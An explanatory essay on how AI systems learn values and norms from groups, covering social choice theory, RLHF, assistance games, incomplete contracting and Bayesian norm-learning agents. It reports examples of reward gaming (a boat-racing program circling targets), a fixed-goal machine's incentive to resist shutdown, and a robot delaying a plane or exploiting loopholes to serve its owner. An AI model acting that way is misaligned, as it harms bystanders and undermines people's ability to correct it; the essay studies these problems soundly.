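# How AI systems learn values from groups, and what this means for cooperative social choice

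## Background on preferences, norms and group decisions

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) research that studies how machines can learn what people want. Most of its methods start with one person and infer their wishes from their choices, ratings or corrections. But the systems that millions of people now use learn from many people at once, and those people disagree. Developers must therefore decide, deliberately or by default, how much each person's wishes count. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have studied conflicting wishes for more than two centuries in the field of social choice, which examines rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision.

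An AI system's *principal* is a person it acts for. A thermostat that learns one tenant's habits has one principal. In a shared flat, it has several, and probably no setting suits them all.

### Preferences, values and norms

A young woman on a full tram gets up, and an old man takes her seat. From her choice, an onlooker infers a *preference*, which is a ranking of one option over another, in this case standing over sitting. This preference may come from a *value*, something she thinks is worth pursuing or protecting, such as the comfort of frail people. She may also be following a *norm*, a shared rule of conduct that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to object to breaches. In her city, young people give up their seats to old people, and other passengers would have looked at her disapprovingly if she had stayed seated.

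If a woman gives up her seat to an old man on a crowded tram, a machine that records only that she prefers standing to sitting will guess wrongly the next morning, when the tram is half empty and she sits down. Her choice could reflect care for the frail or just a local custom, and these motives predict different behavior in other situations. If she cares about the frail, she will probably help the old man with his bag too, and will give up her seat in a city that lacks the custom. If she was only following the custom, she may do neither.

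Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept. Mathematically, it is an ordering of two options. That ordering can be read as a disposition to choose, a liking or a considered judgement, but in each case it leaves out the person's reasons. Health, honesty and helpfulness are "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that someone who puts career before relationships produces the same ranking whether the choice comes from ambition or social pressure.

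Economists know about this difficulty and have proposed fixes, such as leaving out choices that people make under addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that each fix needs a judgement from outside the data about which circumstances distort a choice. That seems right, but preference data still has some value. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves point out, people who compare a chatbot's replies usually answer a narrower question, such as which reply is more helpful, and their answers are evidence about that standard.

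### Learning from one person's comparisons

People recognise a good answer more easily than they can write down what makes it good, so researchers mostly collect comparisons: two options, and a choice between them. To learn from these they need an assumption about how choices arise from wishes. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Each option has a hidden score, its reward *r*, and the probability that the person picks *y* over *z* is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

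P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Suppose *y* has a reward of 2 and *z* a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the person picks *y* with probability 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. With equal rewards the person picks *y* 50% of the time, and with a difference of 3, about 95% of the time.

Training uses the formula to infer rewards from choices, adjusting the rewards until the person's choices become as probable as possible. If she compares *y* and *z* ten times and picks *y* seven times, the best fit sets the reward for *y* above the reward for *z* by the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85. Her three other answers count as mistakes, like those a tired or distracted person makes. Only differences between rewards matter in this model, so adding 100 to every reward leaves every probability unchanged.

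The assumption is rough even for one person. People make systematic errors as well as random ones, and their habits can be mistaken for preferences. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, gives the example of a smart pantry whose owner eats crisps whenever they are in reach, though he would rather eat something healthier. If the pantry learned from his choices, it would keep buying crisps.

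Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies comparison learning to language models. A model that can already produce text writes several replies to a prompt, and annotators, often paid contractors, pick the better of two. Engineers then fit a *reward model*, a function that scores outputs by how much it predicts people will prefer them. Because the reward model is a neural network, it can score replies that nobody has compared. Finally, engineers train the language model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn that this last step can magnify small errors. In an idealised version of this training, a reward gap of half a point between two replies multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by about 1.6 when the penalty is strong,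 and by about 12 when it is five times weaker.

When one person makes all the choices, the main concerns are bad data and a bad model of how that person chooses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers designed RLHF for this setting but have almost always applied it to comparisons from many labellers.

### From many rankings to one decision

List, in *Social Choice Theory*, describes the field as the study of collective decision procedures: how votes, preferences or judgements of individuals become a decision, preference or judgement of the group. Its best-known rule is majority rule, under which the group prefers one option to another if more than half of its members do. With two options this works smoothly. With three it can break down, as the Marquis de Condorcet found in the eighteenth century. Take three friends choosing a holiday:

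| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | lake | mountains | city |
| Ben | mountains | city | lake |
| Cara | city | lake | mountains |

Ann and Cara prefer the lake to the mountains, Ann and Ben prefer the mountains to the city, and Ben and Cara prefer the city to the lake. These two-to-one majorities form a circle, called a *Condorcet cycle*. Each friend has a consistent ranking, but no option beats both of the others by majority vote. If the friends vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the destination. If they start with lake against mountains, they end up going to the city. If they start with mountains against city, they go to the lake.

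Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, favoured counting points. Under the *Borda count*, an option gets one point from each voter for every option that the voter ranks below it. Dividing an option's points by the largest possible total leaves the ranking unchanged and gives the share of voters who prefer that option to another, averaged over the other options. In the holiday example, all three places tie with three points each. The rule usually gives a winner, but the result can depend on options that have no chance of winning. Suppose three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. Then B wins with 7 points to A's 6, although three of the five prefer A to B. If the two voters instead move C to the bottom and report B, A, C, then A wins by 8 points to 7, even though nobody has changed their mind about A against B.

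Reasonable voting rules can also each choose a different winner from the same ballots, and the ballots don't determine which rule to use. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case with 23 voters. Four rank the options A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. In pairwise comparisons, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest of these majorities, A over B, so B wins.

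Three theorems limit what any such rule can do. The economist Kenneth Arrow published the first in 1951. He looked for a rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into one complete group ranking without cycles, and that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* sets these out. The rule must handle any coherent rankings that people may hold. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. No one person's strict preferences may always determine the group's. The group's ranking of A against B may depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that no rule meets all four. The Borda count breaks the last one, as the example of the five voters shows. Conitzer and colleagues draw the general lesson that anyone who combines rankings and wants neither a dictator nor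 a small group with vetoes has to relax that condition.

A voting rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973, and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, that under three assumptions the only strategyproof voting rules are dictatorships. The assumptions are that at least three outcomes can win, that the rule picks one of them without any element of chance, and that voters may have any preferences over them.

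The theorem does not rule out strategyproof rules when preferences have a simpler structure. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three evaluators who rate a chatbot's reply from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two think it deserves a 6. If the system takes the average, honest ratings give 5, but the first evaluator can lower the result to 4 by reporting 0. If it takes the median, the result is 6 whatever low number he reports. The median is strategyproof here because the outcomes lie on a line and each evaluator wants only for the result to be as close as possible to the rating he thinks is right.

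John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is more hopeful, and it starts from richer material. A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for a person, or by that person's lights. Harsanyi assumed that each person chooses consistently among gambles as well as sure things, so that a utility function can represent those choices, with the best gamble being the one of highest expected utility. He assumed the same consistency of the group's choices and, in the version that AI researchers use, that everyone agrees on the probabilities. His last assumption was a form of unanimity: if everyone prefers one prospect to another, so does the group. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

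U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem does not specify the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because a person who did not know who she would turn out to be would assign the same probability to every position.

### Comparing one person's gains with another's

Equal weights mean little unless the utilities are on a common scale. A person's choices among gambles determine her utility function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If Ben's utilities are all multiplied by ten, he makes the same choices but counts ten times as much in the group's sum. The Bradley–Terry model has a similar problem, because a person's comparisons reveal only a mixture of how much she cares and how consistently she chooses. Someone who cares little but chooses consistently can look the same as someone who cares a great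 deal but chooses inconsistently.

Some comparison between people is nonetheless hard to avoid. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, regard it as the most promising way out of Arrow's result, because rankings alone leave out how much each person stands to gain or lose. Parents and doctors make such comparisons every day, roughly and without a formula. Once the numbers exist, a *social welfare function* combines them into one score for each option. (Some writers, *Aggregation* among them, use the same term for Arrow's rules that turn rankings into a ranking.) Three functions are common: the sum of utilities, the minimum, which looks only at the worst-off person, and the product, also known as Nash welfare. Suppose Ann and Ben must choose one of three plans for a car they share:

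| Plan | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 | 6 | **3** | 9 |
| Q | 7 | 2 | 9 | 2 | **14** |
| R | 11 | 1 | **12** | 1 | 11 |

Maximising the sum selects R, where Ann gains a great deal and Ben almost nothing. Maximising the minimum selects P, because Ben does best there, and maximising the product selects Q. For a given total, the product is highest when the shares are equal, so maximising it favours balance but does not require equality.

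Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten changes none of his own choices, but the option with the highest sum changes from R to P and the option with the highest minimum changes from P to R. Q still has the highest product. The product needs a meaningful zero, however, because adding ten to each of Ben's original utilities changes the option with the highest product from Q to R, without changing which option has the highest sum. None of the three functions avoids the problem of comparison, but they need different information. The sum needs gains measured in a common unit, the minimum needs levels measured on a common scale, and the product needs a baseline for each person, such as what happens if the group fails to agree.

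### Learning from a group

If the ten comparisons in which *y* won seven times came from ten different people, the Bradley–Terry fit would still be 0.85, but the three who picked *z* might really prefer it and pick it again tomorrow. Halpern and colleagues describe the standard practice as treating annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy readings of one shared truth. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that current methods assume preferences are homogeneous and static. The practice has some merit for questions of fact, because pooling many independent judgements often cancels out errors, but for questions of value it loses information that no amount of similar data can restore. Halpern and colleagues give the example of two populations, one in which everyone is indifferent between two replies and one split evenly into camps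 with strong preferences. With a single comparison from each person, both populations produce a fifty-fifty result.

A developer who fits one reward to conflicting answers also chooses a way to combine them, because each reply gets a single score. Ordinary reward training behaves much like a Borda count, though few developers intend this. Developers cannot always avoid combining answers by building several systems. Conitzer and colleagues observe that diners who disagree can go to different restaurants, but that a national government may need one system for all its citizens.

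A person who teaches an assistant that serves only her has little reason to mislead it, because she would get worse help. In a group, she may gain by exaggerating, like the evaluator who reported 0 for a reply he thought worth a 3. Exaggerating to advantage is harder for people who know little about the others' answers or the rule for combining them, but Conitzer and colleagues caution against relying on such ignorance.

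The choice of evaluators also matters. With a single principal, collecting more comparisons brings the estimate closer to what she would choose. But if a hundred contractors stand in for a million users, more comparisons from the same contractors only improve the estimate of the contractors' own preferences, and do not reduce any difference between them and the users. Developers have mostly recruited evaluators through online labour platforms. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing from the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, or letting the people a system affects vote for representatives.

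A survey of individual preferences can miss shared norms, however well it samples people. If asked whether they would rather keep to the left or the right, sensible drivers will say it depends on what the others do. The rule that keeps them all alive lies in what they expect of one another. Edelman and colleagues make a similar point about applause, bowing and the duty to vote. Many voters consider what would happen if everyone reasoned as they do, rather than what their single ballot will achieve. Models built on preferences can represent some of this, for example by adding a private reward for following a norm or by letting one person's utility depend on another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider such models partial solutions, because a machine that uses them still cannot determine whether the norm that shapes a person's preferences is fair or oppressive.

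*Cooperative social choice* means group decision-making in which members can gain by reporting their wishes truthfully and keeping to the result. The phrase is not a settled technical term. Cooperative AI, an established field with a similar name, is wider. *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI* (Conitzer, 2024) presents it as concerned with settings that contain many AI systems, people and institutions, and with what can go wrong between them. A cleaning rota in a shared flat is a small example of cooperative social choice if nobody can get less work by exaggerating how much they dislike a task, and if each flatmate is better off doing their share than letting the arrangement collapse. Gibbard's theorem rules out a general method for securing honest reporting, so a group has to find one that works in its particular setting, as the three evaluators can with a median.

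## The argument that a machine must learn values and norms in order to help

A very capable machine can still be useless or harmful to the people around it. The argument for value learning starts from this point and has four steps. First, helping people means acting well by their own standards. Second, nobody can write down in advance everything that people care about. Third, a powerful machine that pursues an incomplete list of aims does harm. Fourth, designers should therefore treat people's aims as unknown and build the machine to keep learning them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the argument its best-known form in *Human Compatible* (2019).

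### From helping to learning

A machine can act by people's own standards without sharing their tastes. In Russell's example, a domestic robot in a vegetarian household has to predict what vegetarians like to eat, but can still cook meat for the neighbours when they borrow it. A machine that improves people's lives by a standard they reject is not helping them in this sense.

Written objectives fail in ways that their designers don't foresee. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing video game, and the program learned to circle the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, regard such gaps between the reward and the intended goal as normal in reward design, not as a sign of careless work.

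A boat that goes in circles harms nobody, but a more capable optimiser is more dangerous because it finds more ways to raise its score, including ways that its designers would have forbidden if they had thought of them. Russell's main example is the software that selects posts for social media feeds. If its objective is clicks, it may do better by making users more predictable than by finding out what they like. In the book he blames this effect for the resurgence of fascism. In his later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he claims only that it may contribute to polarisation and extremism, which is enough for the argument. A machine with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

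Russell instead proposes three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. The uncertainty matters because the machine can get new evidence while it is working, so it can gain by watching, asking and waiting. As he points out in his essay, a machine that could never learn more might as well average over the possible objectives and pursue the average.

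### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a game. It starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how they behave. That method has two faults. First, a robot that watches a person make coffee every morning may adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. Designers can easily fix this by giving the robot the goal of satisfying the person. The second fault, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes people act as they would if the robot were absent. Someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee will instead explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, even though this takes longer than just making a cup.

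An *assistance game* has two players, a human and a robot. At the start, chance draws a state of the world, *s*, and a parameter, *θ*, which stands for what the human cares about. Both players know the probabilities of this draw, but only the human sees *θ*. At each step both players see the current state and choose an action, and the next state depends on the old one, on both actions and perhaps on chance. The human's reward at step *t* is R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ; θ), where *a* is the human's action and *b* the robot's. Both players try to maximise the same expected total:

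r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here *r* is the reward at each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Because the human and the robot share the payoff, the human gains whenever the robot learns something useful about *θ*. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the rules don't mention teaching or learning.

In the paper's example, which Russell retells in his book, a woman called Harriet wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth *θ* dollars to her and a staple 1 − *θ*. The robot begins by treating every value of *θ* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Harriet moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees what she has made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

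Suppose that a paperclip is worth 49 cents to her and a staple 51, the figures in Russell's lecture slides, *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019). If she were working alone she would make two staples. With the robot watching, her choice also serves as a signal:

| Harriet makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $45.90 | $46.92 |
| 1 of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $50.00 | **$51.00** |
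| 2 paperclips | $0.98 | 90 paperclips | $44.10 | $45.08 |

Harriet gives up two cents on her own items and gains $4.08 overall. If she makes two staples, the pair end up with 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each, they end up with 51 of each, worth $51. Her best choice changes where these totals are equal, which is when *θ* is 41/92, or about 44.6 cents. So she makes two staples when a paperclip is worth less than that, two paperclips when it is worth more than 55.4 cents, and one of each in between.

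The robot's replies are also the best it can do. When it sees one of each, it infers that *θ* is close to a half, so 50 of each is worth $50 and 90 of either is worth about $45. When it sees two staples, it infers that *θ* is below 44.6 cents, and 90 staples are then worth about $70 on average. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form an *equilibrium*. If Harriet instead did what was best on her own turn alone, she would make one of each only when *θ* was exactly a half, and the robot would overproduce staples or paperclips whenever she was nearly indifferent. Averaged over all values of *θ*, teaching raises the total by only about 27 cents on $69, but this gain supports the paper's point that a robot should not assume that people ignore its presence.

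The game has a second equilibrium in which the signals are reversed, although Russell writes that this first one is the only one. Suppose the robot responds to two paperclips by making 90 staples, and to two staples by making 90 paperclips. If Harriet strongly prefers staples, she then does best to make paperclips. Her payoff is slightly lower under the reversed code, but once both players use it, neither can gain by abandoning it alone. So even with one human and a shared payoff, the players need a common convention about what an action means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the question of how two independent players arrive at such a convention to future work.

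They also tested teaching on a simulated robot that moved around a grid. An expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, while a teaching demonstration visited other rewarding areas too. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot lost less reward when it had learned from teaching demonstrations than from expert ones. But a program generated the demonstrations, so the result is about what a good teacher could achieve, not how people actually teach.

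The calculations soon become very large. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced them by an exponential factor. It also dropped the assumption that the human is rational, and teaching still emerged in the solutions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) tested assistants with real people. Those trained through an assistance game did better than those trained in other ways, including a method modelled on the usual sequence of pretraining and fine-tuning.

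Uncertainty can also give a robot a reason to accept being switched off. In another of Russell's examples, the robot is about to book Harriet a hotel. As far as it knows, the net value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking at once has an expected value of +10, and dropping the plan has a value of 0. The robot can also explain the plan and let Harriet decide whether to switch it off. There is a 40% chance that she dislikes the plan and stops it, for a value of 0, and a 60% chance that she lets it proceed, for an average value of +30. Letting her decide is therefore worth +18, the most of the three options. The advantage shrinks if Harriet's time is valuable or her decisions are erratic. Russell would not, for example, want a self-driving car to let a two-year-old passenger switch it off on the freeway.

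Learning can also leave the robot certain of something false. If it is certain at the start that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to Harriet, and the true figure is 12, it will eventually become certain of 25 and stop asking. Russell's remedy is to give some probability to every logically possible preference. Designers can only do that for preferences that their model can express, and a model with a single *θ* cannot represent a Harriet who values paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 at weekends.

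### Which side of the road

Drivers in Britain and France both want to avoid collisions. Suppose they don't mind which side of the road they use, and a share *p* of the other drivers keep left. A driver who keeps left passes an oncoming car safely with probability *p*, and one who keeps right does so with probability 1 − *p*, so keeping left is better if *p* is more than a half. In Britain *p* is close to 1, and in France it is close to 0. A robot that knew every driver's preferences perfectly would find them identical in the two countries, and could not tell from them which side to drive on.

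The British prefer to drive on the left only because they expect one another to do so. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in September 1967, drivers' preferred side changed overnight, though they wanted to avoid collisions just as much as before. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue more generally that preferences often result from people's guesses about how their community will respond. To predict a norm, a machine therefore has to study a durable pattern of behaviour in a group.

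A robot could learn which side of the road to drive on by watching traffic for a minute. Researchers have since built simulated agents that learn harder norms by watching a group. The driving norm is also easy to follow, because nobody gains by driving on the wrong side. Many other norms, such as queueing, require people to give something up.

### Contracts and the norms that complete them

Employers face a version of the designer's problem whenever they hire someone. Economists call an agreement that covers every possible circumstance a *complete contingent contract*, and have long recognised that people can almost never write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200. Neither party means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten, though it states no such exceptions.

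Most of the reasons contracts have gaps also apply to reward functions. People can't think of everything, and writing down even what they do think of takes effort. Some contract terms are useless because no court could check them, just as some aims are useless in a reward function because no known method can teach them. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later.

Stronger rewards for what is easy to measure can make matters worse. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this result from contract theory to self-driving cars. Designers can reward speed more easily than consideration for other drivers, so the best reward for speed may be weaker than the strongest one they could set.

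Their main example is a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward function covers only boxes. A human worker whose contract covered only boxes would walk around the vase, because otherwise her employer might charge her for the damage, other people might refuse to hire her, and she would probably feel ashamed. Law and custom add a term about vases to her contract, as she and her employer both knew they would when they signed it.

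Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need outside norms of this kind. A robot needs to predict which actions the community would condemn in each setting, and its design must count predicted condemnation against an action, as guilt does for people. They consider programming a list of norms into the robot as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because what people condemn depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical supplies for injured people, for example, nobody minds if the robot breaks the vase, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods.

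The paper offers no experiment to support the conjecture, though the parallel with contracts is persuasive. A bigger problem is that the robot would be guided by whatever the community actually condemns, and communities have condemned people for marrying outside their faith.

Predicting other people's reactions is only part of getting along with them. *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground* (Dafoe, Bachrach and colleagues, 2021), a commentary in *Nature*, argued that AI research had concentrated on machines that work alone or compete. Its best-known successes were in games such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Most human problems mix shared and conflicting interests, and self-driving cars still coordinated poorly with other cars and pedestrians. When two cars meet at a narrow bridge, one has to give way. In some places a driver who flashes the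 headlights is offering to wait, while in others the driver means to go first. As with Harriet's paperclips, the signal works only if both sides read it the same way.

### Whose goals the machine serves

Harriet's robot learns what Harriet wants, and may harm other people to provide it. Russell imagines that she has double-booked her wedding anniversary with a meeting with the UN secretary-general, and the robot solves the problem by causing a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. A robot that knows Harriet well would never do this if she is considerate, but it would have no reason to avoid it if she is indifferent to other people.

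Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever the effects on others. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In their example of failed direct alignment, Ted builds software to screen job applications and leaves out race to avoid bias, but the software infers race from names and addresses and reproduces the bias in its data. In their example of failed social alignment, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it increases political polarisation, and changes nothing. The system does what Mark wants, but its goal is not consistent with society's.

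Direct alignment can fail because the operator is wrong about her own goals, because she conveys them badly, or because the system translates them into the wrong actions. An assistance game with one human addresses only these problems, although researchers have extended the game to several humans. Mark's case needs a different remedy because his system works as he intended. Korinek and Balwit propose using governance to enforce existing norms on developers and operators and to design new norms for AI systems.

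Rules imposed from outside may not be enough for a capable and loyal machine. Russell argues that if a robot's owner, Harriet, were liable for everything it did, the robot would delay planes in ways that nobody could detect. People leave most legal loopholes alone because they grasp the moral principle behind the law or lack the ingenuity to find the loopholes. A machine that was ingenious enough to find them but did not grasp the principle would have legislators closing loopholes every day. This is an argument for having the machine itself learn norms and consider people other than its owner.

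### Objections and replies

Following instructions is enough for a calculator, or for a machine solving a puzzle with a definite solution, but most instructions are incomplete contracts. Someone who asks for coffee does not want it at any price, or want the robot to hurt people in the queue to get it. Russell treats the request as evidence that coffee is worth more to her than the robot had assumed, other things being equal. The robot can then be useful while knowing little else about her, provided that it leaves the rest of the world much as it found it. That is usually safe, because the present state of the world already reflects what people have chosen to do with it. She can also correct the robot as it works, but taking corrections is already a way of learning her aims. Even perfect obedience to one person would not necessarily help anyone else.

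A newer objection is that language models already know human norms from text. Such models were not yet widespread when Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in 2018. A current model has been trained on laws, etiquette guides and many arguments about who was in the wrong, and would very likely recommend walking around the vase. This answers anyone who thinks that machines must learn norms from nothing, but text is a poor guide to which norms apply at a particular time and place. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, so a model trained on everything Swedes had written up to 1966 would have put cars on the wrong side in 1968. Families and hospital wards also have rules that nobody has written down. Even a model that knows a norm may not follow it. It may predict that people would condemn an action and still take it, if its training rewarded the result. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted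 a machine to predict condemnation and also count it against the action, and learning from text provides only the prediction.

A deeper doubt is whether people have determinate preferences for a machine to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and may have no complete ranking of their options. A woman offered a better-paid job far from her parents may have no settled trade-off between money and family until she has to decide. They also cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a machine inferring preferences from behaviour cannot rule out absurd explanations, such as that people consistently act against their own preferences, even if it favours simple ones.

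This problem weakens the four-step argument less than it weakens the paperclip game. A robot can help the woman compare the two lives without putting a value on her parents, as long as it knows that she would not want it to accept the job for her. Korinek and Balwit similarly consider a full ranking of outcomes unattainable for society as a whole, and settle for a partial one. But if people form preferences while they deal with a machine, the machine can influence what they come to want, as Russell suspects that social media feeds do. An assistance game in which *θ* never changes cannot represent this. The open problems Russell lists include how to keep machines from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

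Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main criticism is that preferences are the wrong target. They call the usual approach *preferentist* and divide it into four claims: that people act, at least approximately, to satisfy their preferences; that rational agents maximise expected utility; that a system serves one person by satisfying that person's preferences; and that it serves many people by satisfying their combined preferences. They reject all four and argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that the people with a stake in that role should negotiate those norms. A system with a narrow task would have to meet the standards of that task, and a general assistant would have to meet an ideal of what a good assistant does.

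A client might want the software that prepares his tax return to hide some of his income. A preferentist design that served only the client would hide it. One that served everybody would have to estimate what the evasion costs every other taxpayer and weigh that against the client's gain. Software that followed the norms of a tax preparer's role would refuse to hide the income, as an honest accountant would, and then look for every deduction the law allows.

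Russell, by contrast, argues that people build machines for the sake of consequences, so it makes little sense to build one that follows moral rules if the results are highly undesirable for humanity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that people can consider consequences when they negotiate a role, and can revise its norms when the results are bad. The dispute is partly about whether the machine should weigh people's interests against each other case by case, or whether people should do so beforehand in a public agreement. For the tax software, the agreement seems better, because everyone can know the rule and object to it. But in a situation that no role covers, the machine would have to estimate what people want.

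Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a research agenda, not a decisive proof. Even if they are right, a machine still has to learn from people. A machine acting as an accountant must find out what its client wants within the law, and somebody has to find out which norms the affected people would accept. Some developers have begun to ask the public for such principles. People can disagree about those too, and can exaggerate their demands when they negotiate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope to reduce the conflict by having many systems with different norms, so that a tax assistant and a tutor need not satisfy one formula for all of humanity.

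## Agents that learn a group's norms by watching it

A group's behaviour can reveal a norm that one person's preferences cannot. If no passer-by, however hungry, picks from a tree full of apples, the tree probably belongs to someone, and people there don't take other people's fruit. Several research groups have built agents that can make such inferences. Most of these agents operate in small simulated worlds, where the experimenters know the true rules and can check what the agents learned.

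### Inferring a rule from what others pass up

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) put four agents among apple orchards beside a river. An agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 0.01 for each action. Apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own marked territory, and its appearance shows whether it is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

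Three of the agents already follow five rules. Some prohibit actions, such as taking apples from another agent's land. Others require a cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once the dirt passes 30%, and a farmer to pay the cleaner in apples. The fourth agent isn't told the rules. It starts with a list of 68 candidates, including absurd ones such as never moving while facing north, and gives each a probability of 5%.

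The learner assumes that the others want apples, that they all follow the same rules, and that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to e^Q, where *Q* is the action's value to the agent, minus a penalty of 1 if it breaks a prohibition. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

Suppose the learner sees the farmer next to an apple on someone else's land. The farmer can take the apple or walk past. Ignoring the cost of moving and everything that happens later, the figures are:

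| | If the rule holds | If there is no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value of taking the apple | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| Value of walking past | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of walking past | 50% | 27% |

If the farmer walks past, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the rule holds:

P(rule | walks past) = (0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.27) ≈ 0.09

One untouched apple raises the probability from 5% to about 9%. After five such observations it is about 54%, and after ten about 96%. If the farmer had taken the first apple, the probability would have fallen to about 3.5%. Once the probability reaches 95%, the learner obeys the rule and plans its route as if it would lose a point for taking that apple.

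The same observation raises the probability of broader rules, such as never stepping on other agents' land or never stepping on any apple. Ideally the learner would compare whole sets of rules, but the 68 candidate rules can form about 300 billion billion sets. It therefore updates the probability of each rule separately, so finding one rule that explains the behavior well does not lower the probability of the others.

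Over 13 runs of 300 steps each, the learner found on average 83% of the five rules, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were ones the others had adopted. Some of the extra rules were harmless, since an agent that must clean the river at 30% dirt must also clean it at 40%. Others were mistaken. The learner sometimes decided that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the cleaner never let it get that dirty. It also tended to miss the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, because the farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand them over and so often appeared not to be following a rule.

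Agents that learn norms by trial and error have needed millions of steps. This comparison makes the Bayesian learner look better than it is, because the learner starts with a working model of its world and a list of possible norms that includes the right ones, and it does more computation at each step. But people learn many local rules after seeing them followed a few times, and the Bayesian learner comes closer to that speed than trial-and-error agents do.

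With all five rules in force, the group's total reward kept rising and few orchards dried up, whereas without them the orchards failed quickly. Much of the benefit came from the cleaning duties. Limits on picking apples in sparse orchards had little effect, perhaps because saving apples for later meant eating fewer now.

### How rules survive a change of members

An agent that believes in a rule follows it, and newcomers who see this come to believe in it too. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested how long rules can last this way in a group of six agents, two in each role. Three of the original six knew the rules. When an agent died, a newcomer with a 5% belief in every rule replaced it. The prohibition on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the group forgot all of its obligations even when agents lived for 600.

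One reason is that a newcomer could watch five others leave apples alone, but a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. The other is probably that every ten steps, agents in this experiment chose again at random which rules to obey, favouring those they believed in more. A cleaner could therefore give up halfway to the river. The next newcomer then saw less cleaning and had less reason to believe in the duty to clean.

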